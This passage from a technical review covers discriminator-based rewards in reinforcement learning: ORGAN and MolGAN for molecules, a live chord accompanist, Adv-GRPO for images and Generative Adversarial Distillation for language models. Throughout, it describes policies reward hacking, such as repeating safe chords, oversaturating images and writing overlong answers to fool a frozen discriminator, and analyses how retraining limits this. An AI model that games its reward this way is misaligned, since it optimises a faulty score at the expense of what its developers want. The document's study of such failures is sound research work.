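| Typical of the data | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.55 | **0.68** |

The policy gets the highest reward from the chain when $\lambda$ is below 0.375, and from the typical molecule when $\lambda$ is above 0.6. A molecule that does fairly well on both rewards is the best choice only when $\lambda$ is between those values.

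ORGAN also divides the reward for a repeated string by the number of copies. At $\lambda=0.25$, a second copy of the chain cuts its reward from 0.70 to 0.35, so the policy can no longer maximize its reward by writing the same string every time. But this rule applies only to exact copies, so a chain with one more carbon atom counts as a new molecule.

### What the discriminator added to ORGAN

Guimaraes and colleagues trained their models on 5,000 small molecules, starting with 250 epochs of maximum likelihood. When the task reward was solubility, ORGAN raised the solubility score from 0.30 to 0.55 and the share of valid strings from 76 to 95 per cent. Training on the task reward alone produced a higher solubility score, 0.78, but the resulting policy tended to write single atoms or monotonous strings such as "CCCCCC", while ORGAN's molecules were more complex.

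That string is hexane, an oily liquid that hardly dissolves in water. The solubility score is based on logP, which measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in an oily solvent than in water, so a high logP normally means poor solubility in water. A good score for hexane suggests that the task reward favored molecules that dissolve poorly in water. A discriminator can keep the policy from pursuing such a reward to an extreme, but it can't show that the reward measures the wrong property.

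The trade-off was similar for folk melodies. With a reward for perfect fifths, an interval that most listeners find pleasant, the task reward alone gave a score of 0.478 and a diversity of 0.100. ORGAN scored about a fifth lower, at 0.372, but its diversity was higher, at 0.268. But when the reward favoured small steps between notes, a version of ORGAN with a Wasserstein discriminator produced less varied melodies than the task reward alone.

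### MolGAN and the collapse to a few molecules

De Cao and Kipf (2018), in *MolGAN*, generated each molecule as a graph, choosing all of its atoms and bonds at once. Their generator minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L=\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{WGAN}}+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{RL}}$$

The first loss comes from a Wasserstein discriminator. The second comes from a reward network, which De Cao and Kipf trained to predict the chemistry software's score because the software provides no derivatives. The generator follows the gradient of that prediction, much as RL-GAN-Net's policy follows the gradient of its value network. An invalid molecule gets a task reward of zero.

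The reward network's early predictions were poor enough to make the generator diverge. De Cao and Kipf therefore trained the generator on the adversarial loss alone for the first half of each run, while the reward network learned, then on the combined loss for the second half. The table shows results for several weightings of the combined loss.

| Weight $\lambda$ on the discriminator | Valid (%) | Unique (%) | Solubility score |
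|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8 | 2.3 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 98.2 | 2.2 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 92.2 | 2.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 88.2 | 2.1 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 86.6 | 2.1 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 87.7 | 2.9 | 0.54 |

A weight of only 1 per cent on the discriminator lowered the solubility score from 0.86 to 0.74. One likely reason is that a Wasserstein loss has no fixed range, while the predicted reward lies between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't give the two losses equal influence, and a weight that works in one system may not work in another.

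The best sum of scores came at $\lambda=0$, with no discriminator in the second half of training, but with severe mode collapse. Only 2.3 per cent of the valid molecules were unique, or about 150 different molecules in a sample of 6,400. Raising the discriminator's weight didn't help, and uniqueness was still only 2.9 per cent with no task reward. These figures would have been even lower if De Cao and Kipf had not stopped training when uniqueness fell below 2 per cent.

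ORGAN did not collapse in this way. De Cao and Kipf reran it and found that 54 per cent of its molecules were unique when they trained it for solubility. They point out that ORGAN penalises duplicates and can generate larger molecules, whereas MolGAN's have at most nine atoms, not counting hydrogen. The size limit cannot explain much of the difference, because the full data set contains 133,885 molecules within that limit, and a random sample of 6,400 of them would be nearly 98 per cent unique.

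The usual diversity score for molecules missed the collapse completely.

| System trained for solubility | Diversity score | Unique (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ORGAN | 0.76 | 54.3 |
| ORGAN with a Wasserstein discriminator | 0.90 | 20.8 |
| ORGAN's task reward alone | 0.75 | 100.0 |
| MolGAN | 0.97 | 2.3 |

The diversity score compares each generated molecule with molecules from the data set, not with the generator's other output, so a generator can score high by repeating a few unusual molecules. Uniqueness accounts for exact repeats but not for near-duplicates. The policy trained on the task reward alone had perfect uniqueness, even though Guimaraes and colleagues had found its molecules monotonous. Perhaps the penalty for duplicates encouraged small variations on the same pattern.

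De Cao and Kipf also trained MolGAN for three chemical properties at once, multiplying the scores instead of adding them. In a product, a high score cannot make up for one near zero. If ORGAN multiplied $D$ by $O$, it would not need a weight, and the repetitive chain in the earlier example would earn 0.09 while the plausible, useful molecule would earn 0.36. Multiplying the scores still did not make MolGAN's molecules varied, and only 2.4 per cent of them were unique. Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020) later combined a GAN with a task reward in *OptiGAN* to generate text and numerical sequences. They reported higher task scores than GAN and reinforcement learning baselines without a loss of diversity.

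### An accompanist that repeats safe chords

In ORGAN and MolGAN, a program computed the task reward. Many current systems learn their task reward from data, which gives the policy more errors to exploit. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator to limit this kind of reward hacking.

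Wu and colleagues trained a policy to play chords while a musician plays a melody. The policy must choose each chord before the musician plays the note that the chord will accompany. They first trained it by maximum likelihood on pop and folk songs, then with PPO on its own accompaniments to counter exposure bias.

The task reward comes mainly from networks trained to recognise which melodies and chords belong together. It also includes fixed penalties, such as one for playing the same chord more than four times in a row. ReaLchords, an earlier system trained on this kind of reward, harmonised well but kept returning to a few safe chords. A policy can avoid the repetition penalty by alternating between two chords, and one musician who played with ReaLchords complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". ReaLchords' chords were also simple, averaging 3.0 different notes on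 the test melodies, compared with 3.3 in the real songs.

Generative Adversarial Post-Training adds a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with those in real songs. The total reward for an accompaniment $y$ to a melody $x$ is

$$R(x,y)=R_{\mathrm{harmony}}(x,y)+R_{\mathrm{rules}}(x,y)-\log\big(1-D(y)\big)$$

The last term is GAIL's reward, which the policy receives once for the whole sequence. A sequence that only alternates between two chords is easy to tell from a real song, so it earns little from this term. A realistic sequence that ignores the melody loses the harmony reward.

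The discriminator receives only the chords. When Wu and colleagues also gave it the melody, the accompaniments became less varied and less harmonious. They suspect the melody helped the discriminator memorise particular songs.

### Why the KL penalty did not prevent the collapse

Wu and colleagues already had a KL penalty and a small reward for keeping the policy's choices random. When they kept both but removed the adversarial reward in one experiment, the policy's diversity score fell from 26.6 to 20.8, about the same as that of ReaLchords.

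The reference model for this penalty sees the whole melody before choosing any chords. It was used instead of a copy of the starting policy, which earlier work had found unsuitable for live accompaniment. Safe chords are probably common in the reference model's output, so the penalty does little to discourage them.

The penalty was also small. Suppose a piece has 32 chord changes, the reference model spreads its probability evenly over ten chords at each one, and the policy always plays the same one of the ten. The KL divergence is then $32\times\log 10=73.7$. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Wu and colleagues used, this lowers the policy's reward by only 0.07, whereas a fall in $D$ from 0.63 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.89. The experiment shows that this KL penalty was insufficient, but a larger coefficient or another reference model might have done better.

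### When the accompanist's discriminator trains

To keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy, Wu and colleagues limited its training in two phases:

1. For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator trains once after every five.
2. For the remaining 800, it trains only when the adversarial reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1.0. Otherwise it stays frozen.

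For a single output, the threshold corresponds to

$$-\log(1-D)=1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D=1-e^{-1}\approx0.63$$

The policy must therefore fool the discriminator more than half the time before the discriminator learns again. However, the rule averages rewards, and $-\log(1-D)$ rises steeply as $D$ approaches 1. Three outputs with $D$ at 0.95, 0.3 and 0.3 have an average reward of 1.24, which is enough to restart the discriminator's training even though their average $D$ is 0.52.

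The discriminator trained 40 times in the first phase and 27 times in the second, or about once for every 30 policy updates, so the policy learned from a frozen discriminator for most of the second phase. The rule restarts the discriminator's training if the policy exploits a weakness that raises its adversarial reward far enough, but it would not do so if the policy lost realism while gaining harmony reward.

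### Results in simulation and with musicians

Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the share of time that the melody note belonged to the chord. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which roughly counts the distinct patterns in a set. The table gives results on new melodies from the three song collections used to train the accompanists, and on a fourth collection they were not trained on.

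| System | Harmony, familiar collections | Diversity, familiar collections | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| Full method without adversarial reward | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Full method | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

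The adversarial reward restored most of the lost diversity on the familiar collections without reducing harmony. Over three training runs, the gain in diversity was several times the variation between runs, but the gain in harmony on the familiar collections was only slightly larger than that variation. Replacing PPO with a version of GRPO gave the same pattern, and adding the adversarial reward raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6.

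In another simulation, the melody came from a second trained agent that could adapt to the chords. The full method again did better than the version without the adversarial reward, with harmony of 0.648 against 0.540 and diversity of 12.9 against 5.7. But the accompanist trained only by maximum likelihood did best on both measures, with harmony of 0.650 and diversity of 18.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the melody agent, which had learned to accommodate its partner, so the accompanist had fewer mistakes to recover from.

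Doubling the weight of the adversarial reward lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and left diversity almost unchanged, at 26.3. Removing all the fixed penalties was worse, because the policy began to produce invalid chord sequences. A discriminator should easily recognise these, but its reward was evidently not enough to prevent them. The training schedule may have contributed, since the discriminator stays frozen while the policy's adversarial reward is low, so it might never have trained on the invalid sequences.

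Twelve experienced musicians then played with three anonymous systems: the maximum likelihood accompanist, ReaLchords and the full method. With each system, they played a set melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. The full method had the highest average ratings for harmony, speed of adaptation and the musician's sense of control. Its advantage over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control.

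This study is better evidence for the method as a whole than for the discriminator alone. ReaLchords was trained on only one of the three song collections and lacked the reward for random choices, and the musicians did not try the version without the adversarial reward. The simulations are better evidence for the discriminator's contribution, because Wu and colleagues changed only the adversarial reward in them.

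### Retraining an image reward model

Image generators exploit learned rewards in visible ways. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) describe oversaturated colours and extreme contrast in images trained on models of human preference, and deformed objects in images trained on rewards for matching the prompt. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent both kinds of flaw with Adv-GRPO, which they used to train Stable Diffusion 3. The policy's actions are the steps that remove noise, and GRPO compares 16 finished images for each prompt.

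One of their rewards is PickScore, a network that learned from people's choices between images. Instead of adding a separate discriminator, Mao and colleagues turn PickScore itself into one. They compare the average reward of the generated images with that of a set of high-quality reference images, and retrain PickScore when

$$\bar r_{\mathrm{generated}}>\bar r_{\mathrm{reference}}$$

The references are supposed to be better, so a higher average score for the generated images suggests that the policy is exploiting an error in PickScore. Retraining then adjusts the last two layers of PickScore's image network to give references high scores and generated images low ones. For example, if the references average 22.5, the policy's average could rise from 21.7 to 22.4 with the reward unchanged, but retraining would begin at 22.6.

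Both reward hacking and real improvement can meet this condition. If the policy learned to make better images than the references, retraining would lower the reward for those better images. Mao and colleagues report that the generated images outscored the references throughout training. If those scores came from the model being retrained, the condition was always met, and retraining never made the references score higher than the generated images, as intended.

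Adv-GRPO raised the PickScore from 21.70 to 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 reached by Flow-GRPO, an earlier method that leaves the reward model unchanged. With a KL penalty, Flow-GRPO reached only 21.84. Mao and colleagues say that a large penalty restricts learning and a small one does not stop reward hacking.

### Rewards for legible text

Another reward measures whether text-recognition software can read the words that the prompt asks for. Mao and colleagues treat this software as a fixed rule, so they cannot retrain it as a discriminator. They combine its score with a measure of similarity to a reference image:

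$$R=\lambda\,R_{\mathrm{text}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{sim}(x_{\mathrm{generated}},x_{\mathrm{reference}})$$

The similarity comes from CLIP, a network that summarises the content of images and captions. The reward is ORGAN's weighted sum with this fixed similarity in place of the discriminator. For legible text, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, the same increase as with Flow-GRPO. Because neither part of the reward changes during training, these results are evidence about using reference images, not about adversarial training.

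### A discriminator built on DINO

Mao and colleagues found that retraining PickScore did not remove all of its biases, so they also tried a reward that did not start from human preferences. They used DINO, a network that learned general visual features from images, and kept it frozen. A small classifier on top of it learns to distinguish reference images from generated ones. It scores the features $f$ of the whole image and the features $f_j$ of $n$ randomly chosen patches:

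$$R(x)=0.7\,h(f)+0.3\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}h(f_j)$$

Here $h$ is the classifier. Its loss pushes scores for reference images above 1 and scores for generated images below −1. The classifier takes ten training steps for each generator step, a far higher ratio than in the music system, though only the small classifier has to learn.

Mao and colleagues call this feedback dense because it draws on many visual features. The policy still receives only one number per image, so the patches can affect which images get higher rewards but cannot indicate which part of an image the policy should change.

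Training on this reward improved several measures that the reward did not include. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69, and the score on a test of whether images contain the requested objects rose from 0.61 to 0.69. PickScore rose only slightly, from 21.70 to 21.90. The method also worked with as few as 200 reference images.

### What people preferred

Experts compared pairs of images for aesthetics, quality (including freedom from distortions) and match to the prompt. Mao and colleagues report win rates of 70.0 per cent for quality and 72.4 per cent for aesthetics in their abstract, but these come from separately trained models with different opponents. They describe the 70.0 per cent as a result for aesthetics in their introduction but for quality in their results section, which the table follows.

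| Adv-GRPO's reward | Opponent | Judged on | Adv-GRPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO with PickScore | Quality | 70% |
| PickScore | Original Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| Legible text | Flow-GRPO with legible text | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| Legible text | Original Stable Diffusion 3 | Match to prompt | 77.6% |
| DINO | Original Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
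| DINO | Flow-GRPO with DINO similarity | Quality | 66.3% |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO with DINO similarity | Aesthetics | 75.2% |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO with PickScore | Quality | 93.5% |

With PickScore, Adv-GRPO reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, and image quality was still lower than the original model's. With the reward for legible text, aesthetics remained slightly worse than the original model's. Only the DINO reward improved all three ratings over the original model.

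Two comparisons show that the reference images alone do not explain Adv-GRPO's improvement. Experts preferred images from Adv-GRPO, which uses a trained discriminator, to those from Flow-GRPO with DINO similarity, which uses a fixed measure of closeness to the references. They also preferred Adv-GRPO's images more than 70 per cent of the time, on both aesthetics and quality, to those of a model trained directly to reproduce the references.

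The precision of these percentages is unclear because Mao and colleagues give a total of 12,000 judgements in their main text but 300 in their appendix. If the judgements were independent and spread over ten comparisons, the margin of error for a 70 per cent win rate would be about 3 percentage points with 12,000 judgements and about 16 with 300.

### When resemblance is the wrong goal

Mao and colleagues generated Adv-GRPO's reference images with another image model, Qwen-Image, making eight for each prompt. The discriminator therefore learned to tell the generator's images from Qwen-Image's, and its reward could favour Qwen-Image's tendencies along with its strengths. The improvement in text may partly reflect Qwen-Image's ability to draw words. When they used anime and science-fiction references in a further experiment, the generator took on those styles. The reward moves the generator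 towards whatever references it is given, so choosing the references means deciding what counts as a good image.

The accompanist has a similar limit because its discriminator learned from pop and folk songs. A jazz progression could earn a low adversarial reward even if it suited the melody.

The two rewards conflict most when the task requires something new. A perfect discriminator gives $D=0$ to any molecule that could not have come from the data distribution. With ORGAN's weight of 0.5, such a molecule can receive at most 0.5, even with a perfect task reward. A more familiar molecule with $D=0.6$ and a mediocre task reward of 0.5 receives 0.55. Real discriminators generalise beyond their training examples, so they are less strict in practice. Most of MolGAN's valid molecules were absent from its training set, but such a molecule can differ from a known one by a single atom.

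Guimaraes and colleagues saw signs of this limit in their results. The GAN-based models produced strings with the same average length as the training data, while policies trained on the task reward alone produced much shorter or longer ones. When the goal was drug-likeness, the best molecules from ORGAN's Wasserstein version scored about as high as the best in the data set, but no higher. Guimaraes and colleagues note that the outliers may be the most valuable molecules in drug discovery.

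If variety is the main concern, a system can reward it directly. DiverseGRPO, by Liu and colleagues, groups the images generated for a prompt by similar content and adds a bonus of $\lambda/|C|$ to each image's reward, where $|C|$ is the size of its group. An image in a group of two therefore gets four times the bonus of one in a group of eight. This extends ORGAN's rule about duplicates to similar images. It raised the Vendi score by 13 to 18 per cent at the same image quality. Because the bonus requires no reference images, it does not pull the generator towards an existing collection, but it also does not discourage images that are varied but unrealistic.

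## Can the agent exploit the discriminator, and does retraining the discriminator stop it?

An agent can exploit a frozen discriminator by overproducing outputs that the discriminator rightly scores highly, or by finding outputs that it scores highly by mistake. A perfect discriminator would prevent only the second kind of exploitation.

### Why a fixed score leads past the target

Suppose a language model, the student, is learning to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. On one prompt, the teacher answers directly 80 per cent of the time and asks a clarifying question 20 per cent of the time. The student does each half the time. If the reward is the log-density ratio, it is $\log(0.8/0.5)=\log 1.6=0.47$ for a direct answer and $\log(0.2/0.5)=\log 0.4=-0.92$ for a question.

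While these scores stay fixed, a student that copies the teacher's 80:20 mixture gets an average reward of 0.19, and one that always answers directly gets 0.47. A student trained only to maximise reward therefore moves from 50:50 past the teacher's mixture to 100:0, a collapse that any frozen discriminator allows.

A KL penalty changes the best response. If the penalty has strength $\beta$ and pulls towards the original student $q_0$, the best policy is

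$$q^*(y)\;\propto\;q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\;=\;q_0(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

| Strength of the KL penalty | Direct answers | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |

At a penalty strength of 1, $q_0$ cancels and the student matches the teacher exactly. A weaker penalty lets the student overshoot the teacher, and a stronger one keeps it short of the teacher. At 0.001, a common setting, the formula gives odds of $4^{1000}$ to 1 in favour of direct answers. GRPO also rescales the rewards, so the formula doesn't describe it exactly, but a penalty this small could not prevent the collapse.

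Retraining the discriminator can also stop the student at the right ratio. If the student overshoots to 90:10, the new scores are $\log(0.8/0.9)=-0.12$ for direct answers and $\log(0.2/0.1)=0.69$ for questions, so the next update makes questions more common. At 80:20 both scores are zero, so neither type of response is favored. The correction works only while the student still asks some questions.

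The discriminator can also score answers wrongly. It learns from the answers the teacher and student gave, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable. If the teacher's answers are slightly longer than the student's, the discriminator may learn to score longer answers higher. That rule works for ordinary answers, but a student that follows it can soon write answers far longer than any in the training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies this kind of shift as a key trigger of reward hacking. A KL penalty can slow the shift but doesn't correct the discriminator's scores.

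### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Companies often sell access to a language model's text but keep its parameters and word probabilities private. The usual way to imitate such a model is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a student model on the original model's answers by maximum likelihood and so suffers from exposure bias. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which also trains the student on its own answers.

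The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that turns the last token's internal state into a single number. It reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $D(x,y)$ for the whole answer. Training has three steps:

1. In a warm-up lasting one epoch, the student fine-tunes on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's.
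2. The student then writes eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO updates it with the discriminator's scores as rewards.
3. The discriminator trains on eight pairs, each containing one of those answers and the teacher's answer to the same prompt.

The second and third steps alternate for two more epochs. The discriminator minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons:

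$$L_D=-\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_{\text{teacher}})-D(x,y_{\text{student}})\big)$$

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the best possible score is the log-density ratio plus a constant that can differ between prompts. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's average.

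The two-answer example shows why. The teacher answers directly while the student asks a question in $0.8\times0.5=40$ per cent of pairs, and the reverse happens in $0.2\times0.5=10$ per cent, so when the answers differ, the direct one is the teacher's four times out of five. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the score difference equals 0.8, which makes the difference $\log 4=1.39$. This is also the gap between 0.47 and −0.92.

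Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The students were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The KL penalty strength was 0.001. Training the largest student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors.

### Scores and human judgements

GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, then rated its own answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings' sum, so 50 means the student did as well as GPT-4o. The table gives results on new LMSYS prompts and the average over three other question sets, Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna. The teacher scored 51.7 on LMSYS and averaged 49.8 on the others.

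| Student | LMSYS: original | LMSYS: fine-tuning | LMSYS: GAD | Others: original | Others: fine-tuning | Others: GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | **48.9** | 46.0 | 46.2 | **47.9** |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | **50.8** | 48.3 | 48.3 | **50.0** |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | **52.1** | 49.5 | 49.1 | **51.0** |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | **48.1** | 46.6 | 47.4 | **48.8** |
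| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | **50.3** | 47.6 | 48.4 | **49.5** |

GAD did best throughout. On the three other sets, fine-tuning helped the Qwen models little or not at all, while GAD improved every student. GAD also beat fine-tuning in seven of eight comparisons with Qwen2.5 14B as the teacher and Llama models as the students.

The differences are smaller than they may appear. If the reference gets 8 out of 10, a score of 49.2 corresponds to a student rating of about 7.7, and 50.8 to about 8.3. The scores also barely separate strong models. The original 14B student nearly equalled GPT-5-Chat on the other three sets, and after GAD it scored higher than its teacher. The scores are therefore a weak measure of how much of the teacher's ability the student acquired.

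People also compared answers from three of the students. GAD's answers won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30 per cent in almost every match-up, against both the original and the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence of a real improvement, although the judges may not have checked whether the answers they preferred were correct.

The fine-tuned 14B student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, yet scored lower. Ye and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning copies local phrasing while GAD captures broader features of style. In their toy experiment, a student limited to a single bell curve imitated a teacher whose distribution had several peaks. Fine-tuning spread the student's probability over all the outputs, while GAD concentrated it on peaks within reach, as expected under the reverse KL divergence.

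### Which parts of GAD matter

Ye and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time:

| Student | Version of GAD | LMSYS | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Full method | **50.8** | **50.0** |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Full method | **48.9** | **47.9** |
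| Qwen2.5 3B | Original GAN loss for the discriminator | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |

Without its warm-up, the discriminator gave such poor feedback that GAD did slightly worse than fine-tuning. When the student had no warm-up, the discriminator could recognise its answers too easily. A larger discriminator didn't help either, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the need for balance between the two networks.

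The benefit of the Bradley-Terry loss is harder to explain. The original GAN loss also has the log-density ratio as its optimal logit, so with perfect discriminators both losses would give GRPO the same advantages. The difference must come from how real networks learn. Comparing answers to the same prompt may let the discriminator ignore how difficult or unusual the prompt is.

### Freezing the discriminator

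To test whether the discriminator needs to keep learning, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a student for one epoch and then froze it. They trained a discriminator on the student's answers for two epochs, froze the discriminator, and resumed training the student with the discriminator's scores as rewards. After about 300 steps, the student began generating answers of up to 1,300 tokens, near the limit of 1,536, while the teacher's answers averaged 329.

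The co-trained discriminator produced no such jump during the rest of its run, which lasted about 1,600 steps after the warm-up. This fits the explanation that unfamiliar outputs cause the jump. Once the student writes overlong answers, the co-trained discriminator trains on them and can learn that the teacher doesn't write them.

Freezing was not the only difference between the runs, because the frozen discriminator also had a different training history. Ye and colleagues tracked only the length of the answers, which would not reveal a subtler exploit. They also compared only constant retraining with no retraining. The music accompanist's discriminator trained about once every 30 policy updates, so retraining at every step may not be necessary.

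Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, made a more closely matched comparison. They started both runs with the same fine-tuned student, Qwen2.5 3B, and fitted the first discriminator in the same way, but continued to refit it in only one run. The student learned from 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written for adults or for children. The discriminator was a simple classifier that used eight inputs, along with their squares and products. The inputs were another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the answer's length, and five measures of its topic.

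With the frozen discriminator, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. The classifier's weights explain why. For answers to adults, length contributed

$$2.57\,\ell+2.75\,\ell^2,\qquad \ell=\frac{\text{tokens}}{2048}$$

to the logit. If the other inputs stay the same and their interactions with length are ignored, going from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises the logit by 2.4. This multiplies the odds that the classifier gives to GPT-5.1 having written the answer by about ten. A negative weight on $\ell^2$ could have penalised overlong answers, but the student had probably written too few of them at first for the classifier to learn one.

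By the end, a randomly chosen demonstration outscored a randomly chosen student answer only 7.6 per cent of the time. The student had learned to outscore GPT-5.1 on a faulty measure. If it had become indistinguishable from GPT-5.1, the figure would have been 50 per cent. With refitting, answers stayed near 648 tokens and demonstrations scored higher 54 per cent of the time.

The next table shows how often another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the trained student's answers to the original Qwen model's, not counting ties.

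| Discriminator's inputs | Starting model | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With length | Fine-tuned | 58.1% | **85.8%** |
| With length | Original | 67.0% | **72.1%** |
| Without length | Fine-tuned | 83.7% | **84.6%** |
| Without length | Original | 83.2% | **84.6%** |

Fine-tuning alone had won 79.0 per cent, so training on the score from a frozen discriminator that took length as an input made the fine-tuned student much worse. But once Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the inputs, the frozen and refitted discriminators did about equally well. For the original model, removing length helped more than refitting did.

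Retraining therefore matters most when the discriminator has a shortcut that the policy can exploit. A designer can remove a shortcut from a list of eight inputs, but a neural network that reads the whole answer can always pick up the answer's length, so the case for retraining is stronger in GAD. However, retraining the image reward in Adv-GRPO reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

### How well GAD's discriminator controlled its student

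Even with a co-trained discriminator, all five students wrote answers to LMSYS prompts that were 13 to 33 per cent longer than the teacher's. The 7B Qwen model's answers averaged 345 tokens originally, 320 after fine-tuning and 414 after GAD, compared with 329 for the teacher. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same change in a smaller student, from 318 to 396 tokens.

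On LMSYS, every student's answers became longer with GAD, although Ye and colleagues write that GAD maintains the original model's distribution of lengths. Their claim is roughly true on the Vicuna questions. A good discriminator should discourage longer answers, because length is easy to detect and the teacher's answers are shorter. The increase is far smaller than under the frozen discriminator, but it could be a mild form of the same exploit. It may also have improved the test scores, since GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail.

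The choice of checkpoints adds to the uncertainty. Ye and colleagues saved a copy of the student every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. A run could contain overlong checkpoints that never appeared in the table of scores. Choosing the highest score also tends to overstate performance, because some of that score is due to chance. If chance moved each checkpoint's score by about 0.3 points and the 32 adversarial checkpoints were independent, the best would be about 0.6 points too high on average. The real effect is probably smaller because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. The fine-tuned models also benefited from the same rule. This selection does not affect the length curves from the frozen and co-trained runs.

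Scores from other judges can show whether the improvement depends on GPT-4o's preferences. Ma and colleagues retrained two of the same students with GAD and used three different judges. The table gives GAD's average lead over fine-tuning, in points, across the four test sets.

| Judge | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in Ye and colleagues' tests | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.5 | 1.1 |
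| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.8 | 1.7 |

GAD stayed ahead on average under every judge, but its lead over fine-tuning almost disappeared in one case. Cui and colleagues got a mixed result from a fifth judge, GPT-OSS-120B. GAD's 3B Qwen student had a higher average score than the fine-tuned student (56.4 against 55.7) but beat the reference answer less often (50.1 per cent of cases against 54.7 per cent). Both teams tested GAD as a baseline for their own methods, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. The improvement appears to be real, but its size depends on the student and the judge.

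Later work also found that the discriminator's accuracy can swing sharply during co-training, so the training may have been unsteady even without runaway length.

### Resembling the teacher is not being correct

A student model can learn to sound like a stronger teacher and still give wrong answers. Cui and colleagues tested a 1.5B Qwen model on Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers. The original model solved 46.4 per cent of them. Fine-tuning it on GPT-5-Chat's answers to LMSYS prompts lowered this to 39.8 per cent, while training it with GAD instead lowered it to 44.0 per cent. Only 3.4 per cent of the training prompts involved mathematics.

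More relevant training data helped somewhat. When Cui and colleagues trained the same model on 30,000 mathematics problems, GAD raised its accuracy from 11.4 to 15.1 per cent on one test and from 43.5 to 45.6 per cent on another. Fine-tuning raised it to 14.0 and 43.8 per cent on the same tests.

A reward that judges the solution can do much more. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics problems with three kinds of reward, using GPT-5.2 as the teacher, and tested it on the AIME, a difficult American competition.

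| Source of the reward | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| GAD's discriminator | 27.5 | 23.3 |
| Overall score from the teacher | 62.5 | 56.6 |
| Checklist written and applied by the teacher | **65.0** | **58.8** |

The two stronger rewards are less practical than GAD's because the teacher must evaluate the student's new answers throughout training, while GAD needs only one set of teacher answers, collected in advance. But their advantage over GAD is large enough to matter to anyone who wants a student that reasons well.

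In a separate test with an open teacher, Hong and colleagues found that the teacher assigned a higher probability to a correct solution than to an incorrect one only 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. With the checklist, the correct solution scored higher 90 per cent of the time. They suggest that the teacher assigns high probability to fluent but flawed reasoning and low probability to correct reasoning in an unfamiliar style. A discriminator that estimated the teacher's probabilities perfectly would still have this weakness.

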